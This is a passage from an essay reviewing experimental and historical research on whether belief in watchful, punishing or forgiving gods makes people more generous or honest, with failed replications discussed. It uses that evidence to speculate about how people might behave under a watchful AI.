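When the other person was a distant fellow believer, players reminded of the moralizing god gave about the same as players who weren't. Lang and colleagues point out that players without a reminder already split their coins almost equally, which left little room for improvement. The labels on the cups also mentioned religion, so everybody received a slight reminder. These explanations are reasonable, but the project still provides no experimental support for the central claim.

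The reminders of secular authority deserve more attention than they usually get, because police are more like an AI than a god is. These reminders did not make players more generous. In all four versions of the dictator game, the estimated share for the more distant person was slightly lower after such a reminder than with no reminder. But students in Sheng and colleagues' study gave more after reading Communist words. Police and a founding ideology may mean different things to people, which would fit the idea that the Chinese result came from values. The differences in the coin games were imprecisely estimated, and the police could not see into the cups, so an AI that people believed was in the room could still have an effect.

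Other studies conflict. Bendixen and colleagues cite Ge and colleagues, who found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and charitable donations and attribute cooperation to concern for reputation. They also cite an experiment among the Ik of Uganda, in which people gave more to a needy member of their community after being reminded that spirits might punish them. The causal claim therefore has some experimental support, but not from the largest dataset.

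### Does the god have to care?

A god's objections to theft and lying would presumably matter most when people are deciding whether to cheat a stranger. Bendixen and colleagues tested this with data from the fifteen sites and registered their analysis in advance.

Bendixen and colleagues had each player list things that anger the god, then measured what share of the list was moral. A list of "stealing, lying, and forgetting the rituals" would be two-thirds moral. Earlier researchers had asked people to rate how much a god cares about punishing theft, lying and murder, which suggests the moral offences to them. People making a list have to think of the offences themselves. Bendixen and colleagues then compared how many coins people would give if their list was entirely moral with how many they would give if it had no moral items.

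Across the sites, players' coin allocations did not reliably differ according to how moral they considered their god's concerns. In the random allocation game between the player and a stranger, people at four sites were around 5 percentage points more likely to put a coin in the stranger's cup if they described their god's concerns as entirely moral. That is about 1.5 coins out of 30, but the estimates for those sites were also compatible with little or no effect. When the choice was between a neighbour and a stranger, the differences were close to zero almost everywhere. In the dictator game, Hadza players who described their god as wholly moral seemed more likely to give the stranger nothing, though that estimate was very uncertain.

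The lists may have been too broad, since a god who condemns murder may not care how people divide coins. Bendixen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only offences that concern sharing and exchange, and then using the older rating scale for theft, lying and murder. Neither change altered the conclusion. However, people who thought their god knew more or punished more did generally give strangers more, and the pattern was clearer for knowledge than for punishment.

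The researchers had chosen each of these gods because local people said it cared about how humans treat each other. Bendixen and colleagues were therefore comparing people who mentioned moral offences more often with people who mentioned them less often, when both had a broadly moral god in mind. Because they could not compare a moral god with an indifferent one, their results do not show that a god's morals are irrelevant. If a god needs some moral concern to influence behaviour, but more concern adds nothing, this analysis would miss the effect.

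Lang and colleagues' results for the local gods give some reason to take the threshold idea seriously. People who thought that their garden spirit or ancestor spirit watched and punished them were no fairer to distant strangers than people who did not. On average, people thought these spirits cared less than the moralizing gods about how people treat one another. So belief in a punishing spirit may change behavior only if the spirit is thought to care about that behavior. But the strangers in the games shared the player's moralizing god and had no particular tie to the local spirit, so players may instead have thought that the spirit had no interest in people from elsewhere.

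People tend to credit even local spirits with moral concern, which also blurs the comparison. In Purzycki and colleagues' data, the moralizing gods averaged 0.87 out of 1 for moral concern and the local ones 0.55. In Tyva, the republic around Kyzyl, the local spirits scored 0.92, slightly above Buddha. When nearly everyone at a site believes a god cares about theft, differences in that belief can't explain much about who cheats.

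Theorists have also proposed that a god who knows, punishes and cares would have more influence than the three separate effects would predict. Bendixen and colleagues found no solid evidence for this, but they add that they probably had too few participants to detect it, so this part of the theory remains largely untested.

### Which came first, big societies or moralizing gods?

The coin games concern individuals, but many of the same researchers have used them to support a claim about history. For most of the past, people lived in networks of a few hundred and could keep track of who was trustworthy. In a state of millions, people deal mostly with strangers. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, belief in gods who watch and punish helped strangers cooperate, which helped societies grow. If that is true, belief in a watcher can change the course of history. But if societies grew large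 before they adopted such beliefs, people evidently managed to cooperate with large numbers of strangers without them.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues reported in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019) that complex societies arose before moralizing gods. They used Seshat, a databank that records the features of past societies century by century. The study covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021). Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods tend to appear only after societies pass about one million people, which they called a "megasociety" threshold. They thought such gods might help hold an existing empire together, but that shared rituals had mattered more to its rise.

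One of their main tests covered 12 regions. For each region, they found the century in which moralizing gods first appeared in the records, then compared how fast social complexity grew in the seven centuries before and the seven centuries after. Their measure of complexity combined population, territory, hierarchy and infrastructure. Complexity grew faster before the gods appeared, the opposite of what one would expect if the gods had triggered the growth.

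The problem was how the paper determined when moralizing gods first appeared. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined its data and code in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Of the 801 observations about moralizing gods, 490 were originally marked "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code converted all of them to "absent", which Whitehouse and colleagues had not reported.

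If the records for a region show "unknown" for ten centuries and then "present" in the eleventh, the conversion makes them show ten centuries without moralizing gods followed by their arrival, even though nobody knows when people there began to believe in them. In 11 of the 12 regions, the records for the thousand years before the first appearance were all "unknown". Only the middle Yellow River valley in China had a century in which researchers had recorded such gods as absent.

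The unknowns were also more common for small and early societies, because evidence of belief usually depends on writing, which these societies often lacked. Historical reconstructions indicate that Hawaiians probably believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans arrived, but in the dataset, Hawaiian moralizing gods first appear once Europeans were there to record them.

Beheim and colleagues reran the analysis using three standard ways of handling missing data, including leaving out the unknown cases. Each time, moralizing gods became likely at much lower levels of complexity. In the before-and-after test, dating each first appearance just one century earlier reversed the result. Using their own model, they estimated that the gods had emerged roughly 960 years before the first record of them.

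Beheim and colleagues found a second problem in six of the regions, where the first record of moralizing gods coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. The databank gave a conquered region the population of the whole empire, so three regions appeared to grow from a few thousand people to around 20 million within a century, just before the gods were first recorded. When Beheim and colleagues left out all six regions, complexity in the others rose gradually, with no clear difference between the periods before and after the gods appeared.

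The critique invalidated the original analysis but did not establish the opposite conclusion as firmly. Once the unknowns are removed, almost all the remaining observations record moralizing gods as present. A model fitted to data with hardly any societies without such gods will tend to predict them everywhere, including in small societies for which there is no evidence. The choice to date the gods one century earlier or three can also reverse the order of events, and the databank can't show which choice is correct.

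Both sides also had a stake in the outcome. The critics included Norenzayan, Henrich, Lang and Purzycki, who had worked on the coin games, and several critics disclosed that they were involved in another online database of religious history.

A member of the original team replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had mishandled cases in which moralizing gods spread from societies that were already complex. If an empire brings its god to a new region, the god's arrival there is not evidence that gods create empires. The team member argued that, with this correction, even the critics' analyses supported the original finding. The point about conquest is fair, but it doesn't supply data for the missing centuries.

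Retraction Watch (2021) reported that the original team retracted the paper in July 2021 after their own reanalysis weakened their conclusions. A notice added to the original study's press release, Keio University's *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019), points readers to a revised version that appeared in June 2022. For that version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, the team expanded the databank and corrected the coding and handling of missing data. They state that the main findings did not change significantly.

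The new work also offered a different explanation for why big societies and moralizing gods so often go together. *Big Gods and big science*, the team's response to commentators, argues that intense warfare and productive farming made societies larger and their gods more moralistic, and that neither change directly caused the other. This is the same kind of explanation as the scrupulous personality in the coin games, because in both cases a third factor produces the link.

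In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) object to every stage of the reanalysis, from producing the data to reporting the results. They consider the origins of moralistic supernatural punishment unresolved.

The same three researchers had by then gone further, arguing in a 2022 paper that moralistic supernatural punishment is probably not associated with social complexity at all, so there may be nothing to explain. This was a considerable shift for Purzycki, one of the critics who had concluded a year earlier that moralizing gods came before complexity. In their summary of the evidence, Bendixen and colleagues cite anthropologists' accounts and interviews with individuals, which show that people in many small societies also expect spirits to punish those who wrong others.

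Older databases can miss such beliefs because their compilers looked for "high gods", meaning gods who created the world, so an ancestor spirit who punishes thieves would not count. Some compilers also used the same code for societies without a moral high god and societies whose visitors had never mentioned one, much as the Seshat analysis did with its unknowns. In *Morality and the Gods*, Purzycki (2025) likewise argues that links between religion and morality are common around the world but take many forms.

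If belief in supernatural punishment is nearly universal, it cannot explain why some societies grew into empires and others did not, though it might still affect how people behave in all of them. The historical dispute therefore gives no good reason either to expect or to rule out that a watchful AI would transform cooperation among strangers.

### Knowing, punishing and caring

The coin games are the better guide for predictions about AI, and they suggest that knowledge and punishment matter more than moral concern. They are less helpful in separating the effects of knowledge and punishment. Lang and colleagues had planned to study the two separately, but so many players agreed that their gods were watching that the answers varied too little to analyse. Bendixen and colleagues measured them separately and found that knowledge was the more consistent predictor. But few people believe in a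 god who knows everything and never acts, so this does not show that knowledge would work alone. In the response-time experiments, all-knowing aliens who never interfered did not bring morality to mind as readily as God did.

If these results carry over to AI, people who are convinced that an AI detects unfair dealing and will act on it should cheat strangers slightly less than people who doubt it. In the coin games, firm believers and firm doubters differed by less than two coins in 30. An AI would probably deter dishonesty less than a god would when the dishonest act takes place only in someone's mind. Keeping a found wallet is a visible act, so the gap between believers and doubters might be larger there.

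An AI's reputation for deep moral concern should add less to its influence than its designers might hope, because it may be enough for people to believe that the AI cares about the specific thing they are tempted to do. An AI that polices only traffic might have as little influence on whether someone keeps another person's wallet as a garden spirit has on whether a player keeps a coin meant for a stranger in another village.

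The prediction about knowledge and punishment is weak for AI because it rests on a correlation, though a consistent one, among believers in gods. The prediction about moral concern is weaker still, because none of the analyses included a watcher that people thought was truly indifferent to right and wrong. Neither prediction covers resentment or defiance, because the researchers recorded where players put the coins and not how they felt about being watched.

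## Reminders of God and the failed replications

Randomly choosing who is reminded of God avoids the main weakness of the coin games, which compared people who already held different beliefs. Both groups should then contain about the same mix of scrupulous and careless people, so any difference in their behavior must come from the reminder or from chance. The reminders in the coin games had no clear effect, but psychologists have run many similar experiments with students and online volunteers. These provide most of the evidence that thinking about God causes people to behave better.

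### Ten sentences and ten dollars

Shariff and Norenzayan published the best-known of these studies in 2007. They seated 50 students at the University of British Columbia in private rooms. Half of the students first unscrambled ten sets of five words, dropping one word from each to make a four-word sentence. For example, "dessert divine was fork the" becomes "the dessert was divine". Five of the sets contained a religious word (spirit, divine, God, sacred or prophet). The other students did no puzzle.

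Each student then played the dictator game with ten one-dollar coins, paired with another student who was really working for the researchers. In the instructions, the researchers promised that nobody else would learn the participant's decision and that the other student would not learn the participant's identity.

Students who had unscrambled the religious words left the other player $4.22 on average, while the others left $1.84. The most common choice also changed, from leaving nothing to leaving exactly half the money. With the religious words, 52 percent left half and 16 percent left nothing, compared with 12 percent and 36 percent without them. The effect size was 1.07, which is very large.

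The second experiment recruited 75 Vancouver residents with an average age of 44. This time everyone unscrambled sentences, so the puzzle itself could not explain a difference between groups. People left $4.56 on average after religious words and $2.56 after neutral ones. A third group, whose sentences contained the words civic, jury, court, police and contract, left $4.44.

That last figure best supports the idea that a machine could take over a god's role, because it suggests that a secular authority can work almost as well. But "civic" and "contract" don't refer to anyone who watches, so the words may have reminded people of fairness rather than of being watched. Later experiments with reminders of secular authority, in the coin games and in China, gave conflicting results.

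Shariff and Norenzayan's result with the religious words is ambiguous in the same way. The words may have made people feel that a supernatural being was watching them, as the supernatural monitoring hypothesis holds. Or they may have made generous behaviour come more easily because people associate words such as "prophet" with charity. In a follow-up study, the religious words changed neither people's mood nor their empathy, which rules out those two explanations but does not show which of the first two is right.

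Shariff and Norenzayan cited experiments with pictures of eyes to support the idea of a watcher. In one, people gave more in the dictator game when the computer background showed stylized eyespots. In another, people paid more into an "honesty box" for drinks in a university lounge when a picture of eyes was displayed. Nobody believes that a picture can see them, so if such pictures work, a camera symbol on a wall might too. However, these cues are as slight as a word in a puzzle, and the puzzle results have not replicated well.

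The original results contained warning signs. In the first experiment, the religious words seemed to affect atheists at least as much as believers, raising their gifts by $2.95 compared with $1.88. In the second, which used a stricter definition of atheism, the effect on atheists nearly disappeared. Each group also had only 25 people. The reported statistics imply that the true difference could plausibly be between about $1.10 and $3.70 in the first experiment, and between about $0.40 and $3.60 in the second.

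### Were people already too generous?

Gomes and McCullough published a preregistered replication of Shariff and Norenzayan's work in 2015, with 650 people. Participants gave $4.28 after religious words and $4.49 after neutral ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) reports these results along with two new experiments. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one other attempt, a 2017 study by Miyatake and Higuchi with Japanese students, and records both as failures. Miyatake and Higuchi suggested that words drawn from Christianity might be the wrong reminder for people in Japan, but that cannot explain the result of the larger replication.

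Shariff and Norenzayan replied that the replication had not given their idea a fair test. Its participants who saw neutral words gave away 45 percent of their money, compared with 14 to 33 percent in five earlier experiments. If reminders of God work by restraining selfishness, they can have little effect on people who are already splitting the money almost equally. The replication could have found an effect only if people had become "hyperfair" and given away more than half.

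The objection is reasonable, but gifts after neutral words varied widely around their $4.49 average. Their standard deviation was $3.49, which is very large when gifts can only range from $0 to $10, so many people must have given far less than the average and many others far more. The religious words could therefore still have made selfish people more generous, though there were fewer such people than in the original experiments.

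Billingsley and colleagues then addressed the objection by running the experiment online, where participants never meet the researchers and have less reason to try to impress them. Participants had one dollar to divide, and those who unscrambled neutral sentences gave away 28 percent of it, within the range that Shariff and Norenzayan had considered suitable. Religious words still made no difference to how much people gave.

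The table compares the four experiments that used the ordinary dictator game. It leaves out the Vancouver residents who unscrambled secular words, and the row for Billingsley and colleagues covers only people who did the word puzzles.

| Experiment | People | Share given after religious words | Share given after neutral words or no puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shariff and Norenzayan, students | 50 | 42% | 18% |
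| Shariff and Norenzayan, Vancouver residents | 50 | 46% | 26% |
| Gomes and McCullough | 650 | 43% | 45% |
| Billingsley and colleagues, first online experiment | 489 | 27% | 28% |

In their second experiment, Billingsley and colleagues made it even easier to be selfish. Both players started with 50 cents, and the dictator received another 50. The dictator could give the other player up to 50 cents or take up to 50 cents from them. People who had seen neutral words took 3 cents on average, and people who had seen religious words took 7 cents. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it does not suggest that the religious words restrained anyone.

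A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers calculated how well each predicted their data. In the first experiment, the data were 6 to 16 times more likely if religious words had no effect than if they had the effect that proponents expected, depending on how the researchers modelled that effect. In the second, they were 9 to 20 times more likely. The conclusion also held among religious participants alone.

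### Writing about God

Other participants in the same two experiments received an explicit reminder of God. They spent five minutes writing about their beliefs and feelings about God and their religion or, if they were not religious, about what the idea of God meant to them. A comparison group wrote about things they had at home.

Among religious participants, those who wrote about God gave 38 cents of their dollar and those who wrote about their home gave 32. In the game that allowed taking, those who wrote about God gave 5 cents on average, while the comparison group took 1 cent. The effect size was about 0.2 in both experiments. Non-religious participants showed no consistent pattern, giving about 5 cents more after writing about God in one experiment and about 5 cents less in the other.

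Neither result for religious participants was statistically significant on its own. Billingsley and colleagues combined them, obtained an effect size of 0.21 with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.27, and concluded that the effect was small but reliable. This interval looks too narrow, because their method estimates uncertainty partly from how much the studies disagree, and these two happened to agree almost perfectly. A simpler calculation, based on the uncertainty they report for each experiment, gives an interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.43. The essays may well have had an effect, but the evidence is weaker than the reported interval suggests.

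The groups in both experiments also lost people unevenly. In the first experiment, 88 people remained in the group that wrote about God and 152 in the group that wrote about their home. In the second, 103 and 148 remained. Some people dropped out, and the researchers excluded others for reasons such as writing too little or guessing the purpose of the study. If those who gave up on the God essay were less generous than those who finished it, the remaining group would look more generous even if the essay changed nobody's behaviour.

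Participants given any explicit reminder of God may guess what the researchers are looking for, for example when they write about God and then have to share money with a stranger. Excluding those who voice this suspicion helps, but some people will have it and not mention it.

Religious participants gave more than non-religious ones whether or not they received a reminder, by 8.6 cents in the first experiment and 7 cents in the second. These gaps are slightly larger than the effect of writing about God. They could reflect a lasting influence of belief, but religious people may also differ in personality or worry more about seeming stingy.

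### Two corrections and two answers

Shariff and colleagues combined the results of 92 religious priming experiments in a meta-analysis. In the 25 that measured prosocial behaviour, reminders of religion had an average effect size of 0.27. The reminders did not appear to affect non-religious participants.

Shariff and colleagues adjusted for publication bias with a method called trim and fill. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely, with as many below the average as above it. If small studies with weak or negative results seem to be missing, the method adds imaginary ones to fill the gap and recalculates the average. This reduced the effect to 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.32.

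Van Elk and colleagues then analysed the same data with two other corrections. One of them, PET-PEESE, estimates the effect that an infinitely large study would find. Suppose that studies of 50 people find an average effect of 0.56 and studies of 200 people find 0.28. The larger studies have half the statistical uncertainty and half the effect, so extending that trend to a study with no uncertainty gives an effect of zero. For the real studies, PET-PEESE gave an estimate that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

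The other method, a Bayesian bias correction, estimates the effect under several assumptions about how journals and researchers might filter results, for example by publishing only some of the studies that find no effect. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the assumptions that fit the data best. The result largely matched Shariff and colleagues' conclusion that reminders of religion make people more prosocial.

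The two answers differ because the methods rest on different assumptions about why small studies report larger effects. If it is mainly because small studies that find no effect go unpublished, it makes sense to extend the line to a standard error of zero, as PET-PEESE does. But researchers who run small studies may also use stronger reminders or supervise participants more closely. Some of the larger effects would then be real, and subtracting them, as PET-PEESE does, would be an error.

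Billingsley and colleagues say that trim and fill tends to correct too little and PET-PEESE too much. Nichols, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior*, add that PET-PEESE can be unreliable when the true effect is small or the studies vary greatly. The 92 experiments vary in their reminders, tasks and kinds of people. The true effect could therefore lie between the two estimates, and more calculation with the same studies is unlikely to find it.

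Preregistered studies are better evidence because researchers who announce a study in advance cannot easily hide a disappointing result. Billingsley and colleagues combined the three preregistered experiments that used implicit religious reminders with the dictator game, two of which were their own. The average effect was −0.07, meaning people gave slightly less after the religious words. The confidence interval just excluded zero, but it came from the same method that made the essay results look so precise, so it is more sensible to conclude that the words had no effect than that they made people less generous.

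Research on reminders of God has also had replication problems outside the study of generosity. In 2015 Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported that such reminders encouraged people to take risks, with statistically significant results in all nine of their studies. Even if each study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all nine would do so only about 13 percent of the time. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports preregistered replications of two of the nine studies, with 1,104 people in total, and neither reproduced the original effect.

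Van Elk and colleagues called for large preregistered replications to settle the matter. A proposal on the website of the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on religion, describes a Religious Replication Project that would run such studies in several countries. The project would also invite the researchers who first reported a disputed effect to help design the new test, which should make it harder for them to dismiss a negative result.

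### The Ten Commandments in 25 laboratories

One famous experiment on cheating has already been tested this way. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked students to write down either all the Ten Commandments they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. The students then had a few minutes to search grids of numbers for two that added up to 10. Some of them kept their worksheets and only reported how many grids they had solved, so they could exaggerate without being caught.

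Students who could exaggerate their scores claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids if they had recalled books and 2.77 if they had recalled the Commandments. Students who had to hand in their worksheets solved about 3.1 whichever list they had written. Recalling the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 students, using a plan that the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria. Students who could exaggerate claimed an average of 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books. The confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.31, which rules out anything close to the original reduction of 1.45 grids. None of the laboratories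 found a clear reduction.

This result matters because anyone who spends two minutes writing down the Ten Commandments will notice the religious content. If conscious reminders generally made people honest, this one should have had some effect.

However, there was very little cheating to prevent in the replication. In the original experiment, students who had recalled books claimed 1.16 more grids when they could exaggerate than when they could not. In the replication, the gap was only 0.15, and the true gap could have been zero. Shariff and Norenzayan's objection about generosity therefore applies here too, because a reminder cannot do much to change the behavior of people who are already honest.

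The temptation to cheat may have been too weak. Two participants chosen at random would receive $10 for each grid they claimed, so in a laboratory with 200 participants, claiming one extra grid was worth an average of 10 cents. Still, students who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.24 more grids when they could exaggerate than when they could not, and the confidence interval excluded zero. This suggests some cheating even among the students expected to be most honest, whereas in 2008 recalling the Commandments had seemed to eliminate it.

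Verschuere and colleagues also asked students how religious they were and whether they believed in God. Recalling the Commandments was no more effective in laboratories with more religious students. This analysis compared whole laboratories, so it could have missed an effect on individual believers. The Commandments may also be a poor reminder of a watcher. Someone can list "do not steal" as a rule from school without thinking that God is present. Writing an essay about God is more likely to bring God to mind.

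### Prayer calls and religious music

Sounds with religious meaning can also serve as reminders. Nichols and colleagues describe two experiments by Aveyard in which participants in the Middle East took an unsupervised maths test and could earn more by lying about their score. In one, participants first unscrambled Arabic sentences, and religious themes in the sentences did not make them more honest. In the other, participants who heard the Islamic call to prayer reported their scores more honestly than those who did not.

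The contrast fits the idea that a cue works only if people have learned what it stands for. Many Muslims hear the call to prayer several times a day throughout their lives, as a signal to stop what they are doing and turn to God, whereas a word in a puzzle has no such history. But the evidence comes from a single experiment, which needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

Lang and colleagues tested a similar idea with instrumental religious music in a study separate from the coin games. Participants solved number grids like those in the Ten Commandments experiment and reported their own scores. Religious music did not reduce cheating overall, but participants who were more religious claimed less money after hearing it.

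Nichols and colleagues, who included Lang, tried to confirm this with 408 people in the United States, the Czech Republic and Japan. Participants saw dots flash on a divided screen 200 times and said which side had more. Choosing the right-hand side always paid more, even when participants could see that the left side had more dots. The computer recorded the correct answer each time, so the researchers could observe profitable mistakes directly instead of guessing from a total. Throughout the task, participants heard religious music, secular music or white noise through headphones, or had no sound.

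The music again made no difference overall, and this time people who described themselves as more religious did not respond to it differently either, so the earlier finding failed to replicate. But Nichols and colleagues had also planned to look at whether people belonged to a religious organisation of the kind the music came from, and at how often they took part in rituals. Members who took part in rituals cheated less than their peers while listening to religious music.

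This could mean that rituals, unlike belief alone, teach people to connect the music with moral rules. The result could also have arisen by chance, as can happen when researchers test several subgroups. Only 102 people across three countries heard the religious music, and most people in two of those countries, Japan and the Czech Republic, have no religious affiliation. The finding therefore probably depends on a small number of participants, and it is promising but not established.

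### An AI in the background and an AI that announces itself

Faint reminders of God do little or nothing to make people more generous. The evidence comes from preregistered experiments with large samples, some of them designed to address the strongest objection. Conscious reminders may make believers slightly more generous, but the evidence for this is two experiments with uneven dropout and a meta-analysis that other researchers dispute. There is less evidence on cheating. Reminders of the Ten Commandments had no effect, and the positive results for religious sounds come from one experiment and a few subgroups.

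A watchful AI could likewise remain in the background, visible only as a small symbol on a phone or a camera that everyone has stopped noticing. If people who already believe that the AI watches them respond to these cues as they respond to religious words in a puzzle, the cues should not increase compliance. Someone who finds a wallet beneath a camera they pass every day would be about as likely to keep it as if the camera were out of sight. This prediction is moderately strong for generosity towards strangers and weaker for honesty.

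Belief in the AI could still affect behavior even if reminders of it did not. Priming experiments can show whether a reminder adds to the effect of belief, but they cannot measure the effect of belief itself, because they compare people who have just had a reminder with people who have not, and both groups include believers. A person whose belief in God affects everything they do might act the same way with or without the word "divine" in a puzzle. The experiments would then find no effect, even though the belief was powerful.

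An AI could also send the finder a message at the moment of temptation, saying that it has seen the wallet and knows who owns it. This is closer to writing about God, because nobody could overlook it. The essay experiments suggest that people who already accept that the AI is watching might comply slightly more, perhaps by the equivalent of 6 cents more from each dollar, while people who don't accept this would change little or not at all. This prediction is weak because the effect is uncertain even for God.

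Such a message would give people new information. The person with the wallet learns that the AI has noticed this particular wallet and may act, whereas a believer who writes an essay about God learns nothing new about whether God is watching. That person could become much more honest because they now expect to be caught. The religious experiments are therefore a better guide to how people would respond to a general notice repeated every morning than to the first announcement. People would soon learn nothing new from the repeated notice, so it would work only as a reminder.

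The form of the reminder would probably matter too. An AI that asked people to read a code of conduct before a task would be repeating the Ten Commandments experiment, and this probably wouldn't have much effect. A sound might work better if people had learned to associate it with the AI's judgement, as many Muslims associate the call to prayer with God. But the call to prayer has been part of worship for centuries, while a new AI would start with a notification tone, which people mostly associate with messages they can ignore.

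## Punishing gods, forgiving gods and what benevolence does

Most of these reminders mentioned God or religion without saying what the god was like. A Christian who writes about God for five minutes may think of a stern judge, or of a father who forgives his children whatever they have done. If thinking of the judge makes people more honest and thinking of the father makes them less honest, an experiment that doesn't separate the two could find no effect. Lane (2019), in *The differential effects of Jesus and God on distributive behaviour*, compared the effects of God and Jesus on how Christians shared money in a dictator game, and concluded that two concepts from the same religion can affect sharing differently.

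The watcher's character matters for AI too, because "benevolent" can mean forgiving or caring. A forgiving watcher lets people off, while a caring one wants them to do well and may punish them partly for that reason, as parents do. Someone who keeps a lost wallet has little to fear from a forgiving AI, but a caring AI might fine them because it also cares about whoever lost the wallet. Researchers have rarely separated forgiveness from care. Their questionnaires usually contrast a kind god with a harsh one and treat "forgiving" and "loving" as parts of the same kindness.

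### Twenty sums and a faulty program

In *Mean Gods Make Good People*, Shariff and Norenzayan (2011) gave students a maths test on a computer. Each student sat alone behind a closed door and added up 20 sets of ten numbers without paper or a calculator. The answer appeared on the screen a few seconds after each question unless the student pressed the spacebar first. The experimenters told students this was a glitch and asked them to press the spacebar every time. They counted how often each student let the answer appear.

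The students also rated how well 14 words described their God, or the God of their culture if they did not believe in God. Seven words were kind, such as forgiving, loving and gentle, and seven were harsh, such as vengeful, punishing and terrifying. Each student's score was the average harsh rating minus the average kind rating, so a student who rated the harsh words 3 out of 7 and the kind words 6 would score −3.

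In the first study, 61 students let the answer appear on an average of about 11 of the 20 questions. Those who saw God as harsher were less likely to be among the heavier cheats. Neither belief in God nor devoutness made a difference.

These students had rated God after the test, so, as in the coin games, their behaviour could have affected their ratings. In a second study, 39 students rated God online in the days before the test, in a questionnaire made up mostly of irrelevant questions. The link was still there, even after accounting for how conscientious the students were. Each extra point of harshness went with about 1.3 fewer revealed answers, so the two imaginary students above would differ by about four answers out of 20.

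That is a large difference, but the study had so few students that, given the reported uncertainty, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.1 answers per point. More than a third of the students in the second study were atheists or agnostics, who had no reason to fear the God they were rating. If fear of punishment kept students honest, the link should have been clearly stronger among believers. It was stronger among them, but not by enough to rule out chance.

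Other evidence is mixed. In the coin games, people with more watchful and punishing gods were slightly fairer to distant fellow believers, but Billingsley and colleagues found no sign that reminders of God worked better on people who saw God as punishing. Shariff and Norenzayan themselves described the link between a comforting God and cheating as provocative and said it needed more evidence.

### Writing about forgiveness

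Experiments can avoid the problem that people choose their own image of God. DeBono, Shariff and colleagues (2017), in *Forgive Us Our Trespasses*, randomly assigned Christians to read and write about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving human, a punishing human or something neutral. Those who wrote about a forgiving God stole more money than the others in two experiments and cheated more on a maths assignment in a third.

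*Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (Shariff and Rhemtulla, 2012) describes an early version of this work. Participants wrote for ten minutes about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving human or a punishing human. They then solved anagrams and paid themselves for each correct answer, believing that nobody would check. Those who had written about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much, while those in the other three groups took less than 50 cents too much.

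The essays about humans show that thinking about forgiveness in general doesn't make people behave less morally. A forgiving neighbour has no say over money taken in a laboratory, whereas a Christian may expect God to see the theft and pardon it. A watchful AI would be in God's position, since it would both see the wrongdoing and decide whether to forgive it.

People in the experiment's neutral group stole so little that an essay about a punishing God could hardly have reduced theft. The evidence that a promise of forgiveness encourages theft is therefore better than the evidence that a threat of punishment prevents it. Both come from a line of research in which famous results have failed to replicate.

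Forgiveness might have this effect because it clears past offences, so people feel free to offend again, an idea that Shariff and Rhemtulla mention. *When a Good God Makes Bad People* suggests that a kind god could also undermine honesty without forgiving anyone. It discusses three roommates who found a widow's savings in a couch, and argues that they would have kept the money if they had believed that God sent the couch to help with one roommate's debts. This argument rests on one story, not an experiment, but it applies easily to the lost wallet. A finder who believes a kindly AI arranges events for their benefit might assume the wallet is a gift, although the AI, unlike God, could send a message saying that it isn't.

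A forgiving watcher might also make people feel that they must punish wrongdoers themselves. *Divine Forgiveness and Human Support for State-Sanctioned Punishment* reports four studies in which reminding participants of a forgiving God did not increase their support for punishment by the state. So there is no evidence yet that a lenient AI would lead people to demand harsher courts.

### Heaven, hell and crime

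Shariff and Rhemtulla looked for the same pattern across countries. They used surveys from 1981 to 2007 in which 143,197 people in 67 countries said whether they believed in heaven and in hell. To measure crime, they took United Nations figures on ten offences, from homicide to car theft, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

Their model predicts a country's crime rate from its levels of belief in heaven and hell together, with everything measured in standard deviations. The coefficient was 1.96 for heaven and −1.94 for hell. Taken literally, if two countries believe equally in heaven but belief in hell is one standard deviation higher in the second, the second should have almost two standard deviations less crime. The coefficients shrank only to 1.82 and −1.70 after accounting for 13 other features, including income, inequality, imprisonment and religious attendance.

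These coefficients are so large because belief in heaven and belief in hell rise and fall together. Two coefficients of this size are possible only if the beliefs correlate at about 0.87 or more. The difference between the percentages of people who believe in heaven and in hell explained 54 percent of the variation in crime. If the model with both beliefs explained about as much, the beliefs must correlate at around 0.93, and each belief alone would correlate only weakly with crime (roughly 0.15 for heaven and −0.12 for hell). Crime is therefore higher in countries where many people believe in heaven but not in hell, but it isn't notably lower wherever many people believe in hell. Pairs of countries with similar levels of belief in heaven but very different levels of belief in hell must be rare.

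The pattern also varied by offence. Shariff and Rhemtulla advise readers to trust only the results that pass a strict statistical threshold, because they ran many tests. With the other features included, each belief's links with assault, rape, theft and drug crime passed it. Official figures for these offences depend heavily on whether victims report them and what the police choose to pursue. Homicide is harder to hide and was the only crime with figures for all 67 countries, but its link with the two beliefs was weaker and missed the threshold.

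Even a solid correlation between countries would not show who commits the crimes. Shariff and Rhemtulla point out that widespread belief in a forgiving God might lead a whole society to value forgiveness over punishment, which could affect crime among both believers and unbelievers. Belief in heaven is also a poor measure of belief in forgiveness, since a person can believe in a heaven that few people get into. The crime figures add little to what the experiments suggest about a forgiving AI.

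### What kind gods may be good for

All of these studies measured wrongdoing. Studies of good deeds have found more evidence that belief in kind gods improves behavior.

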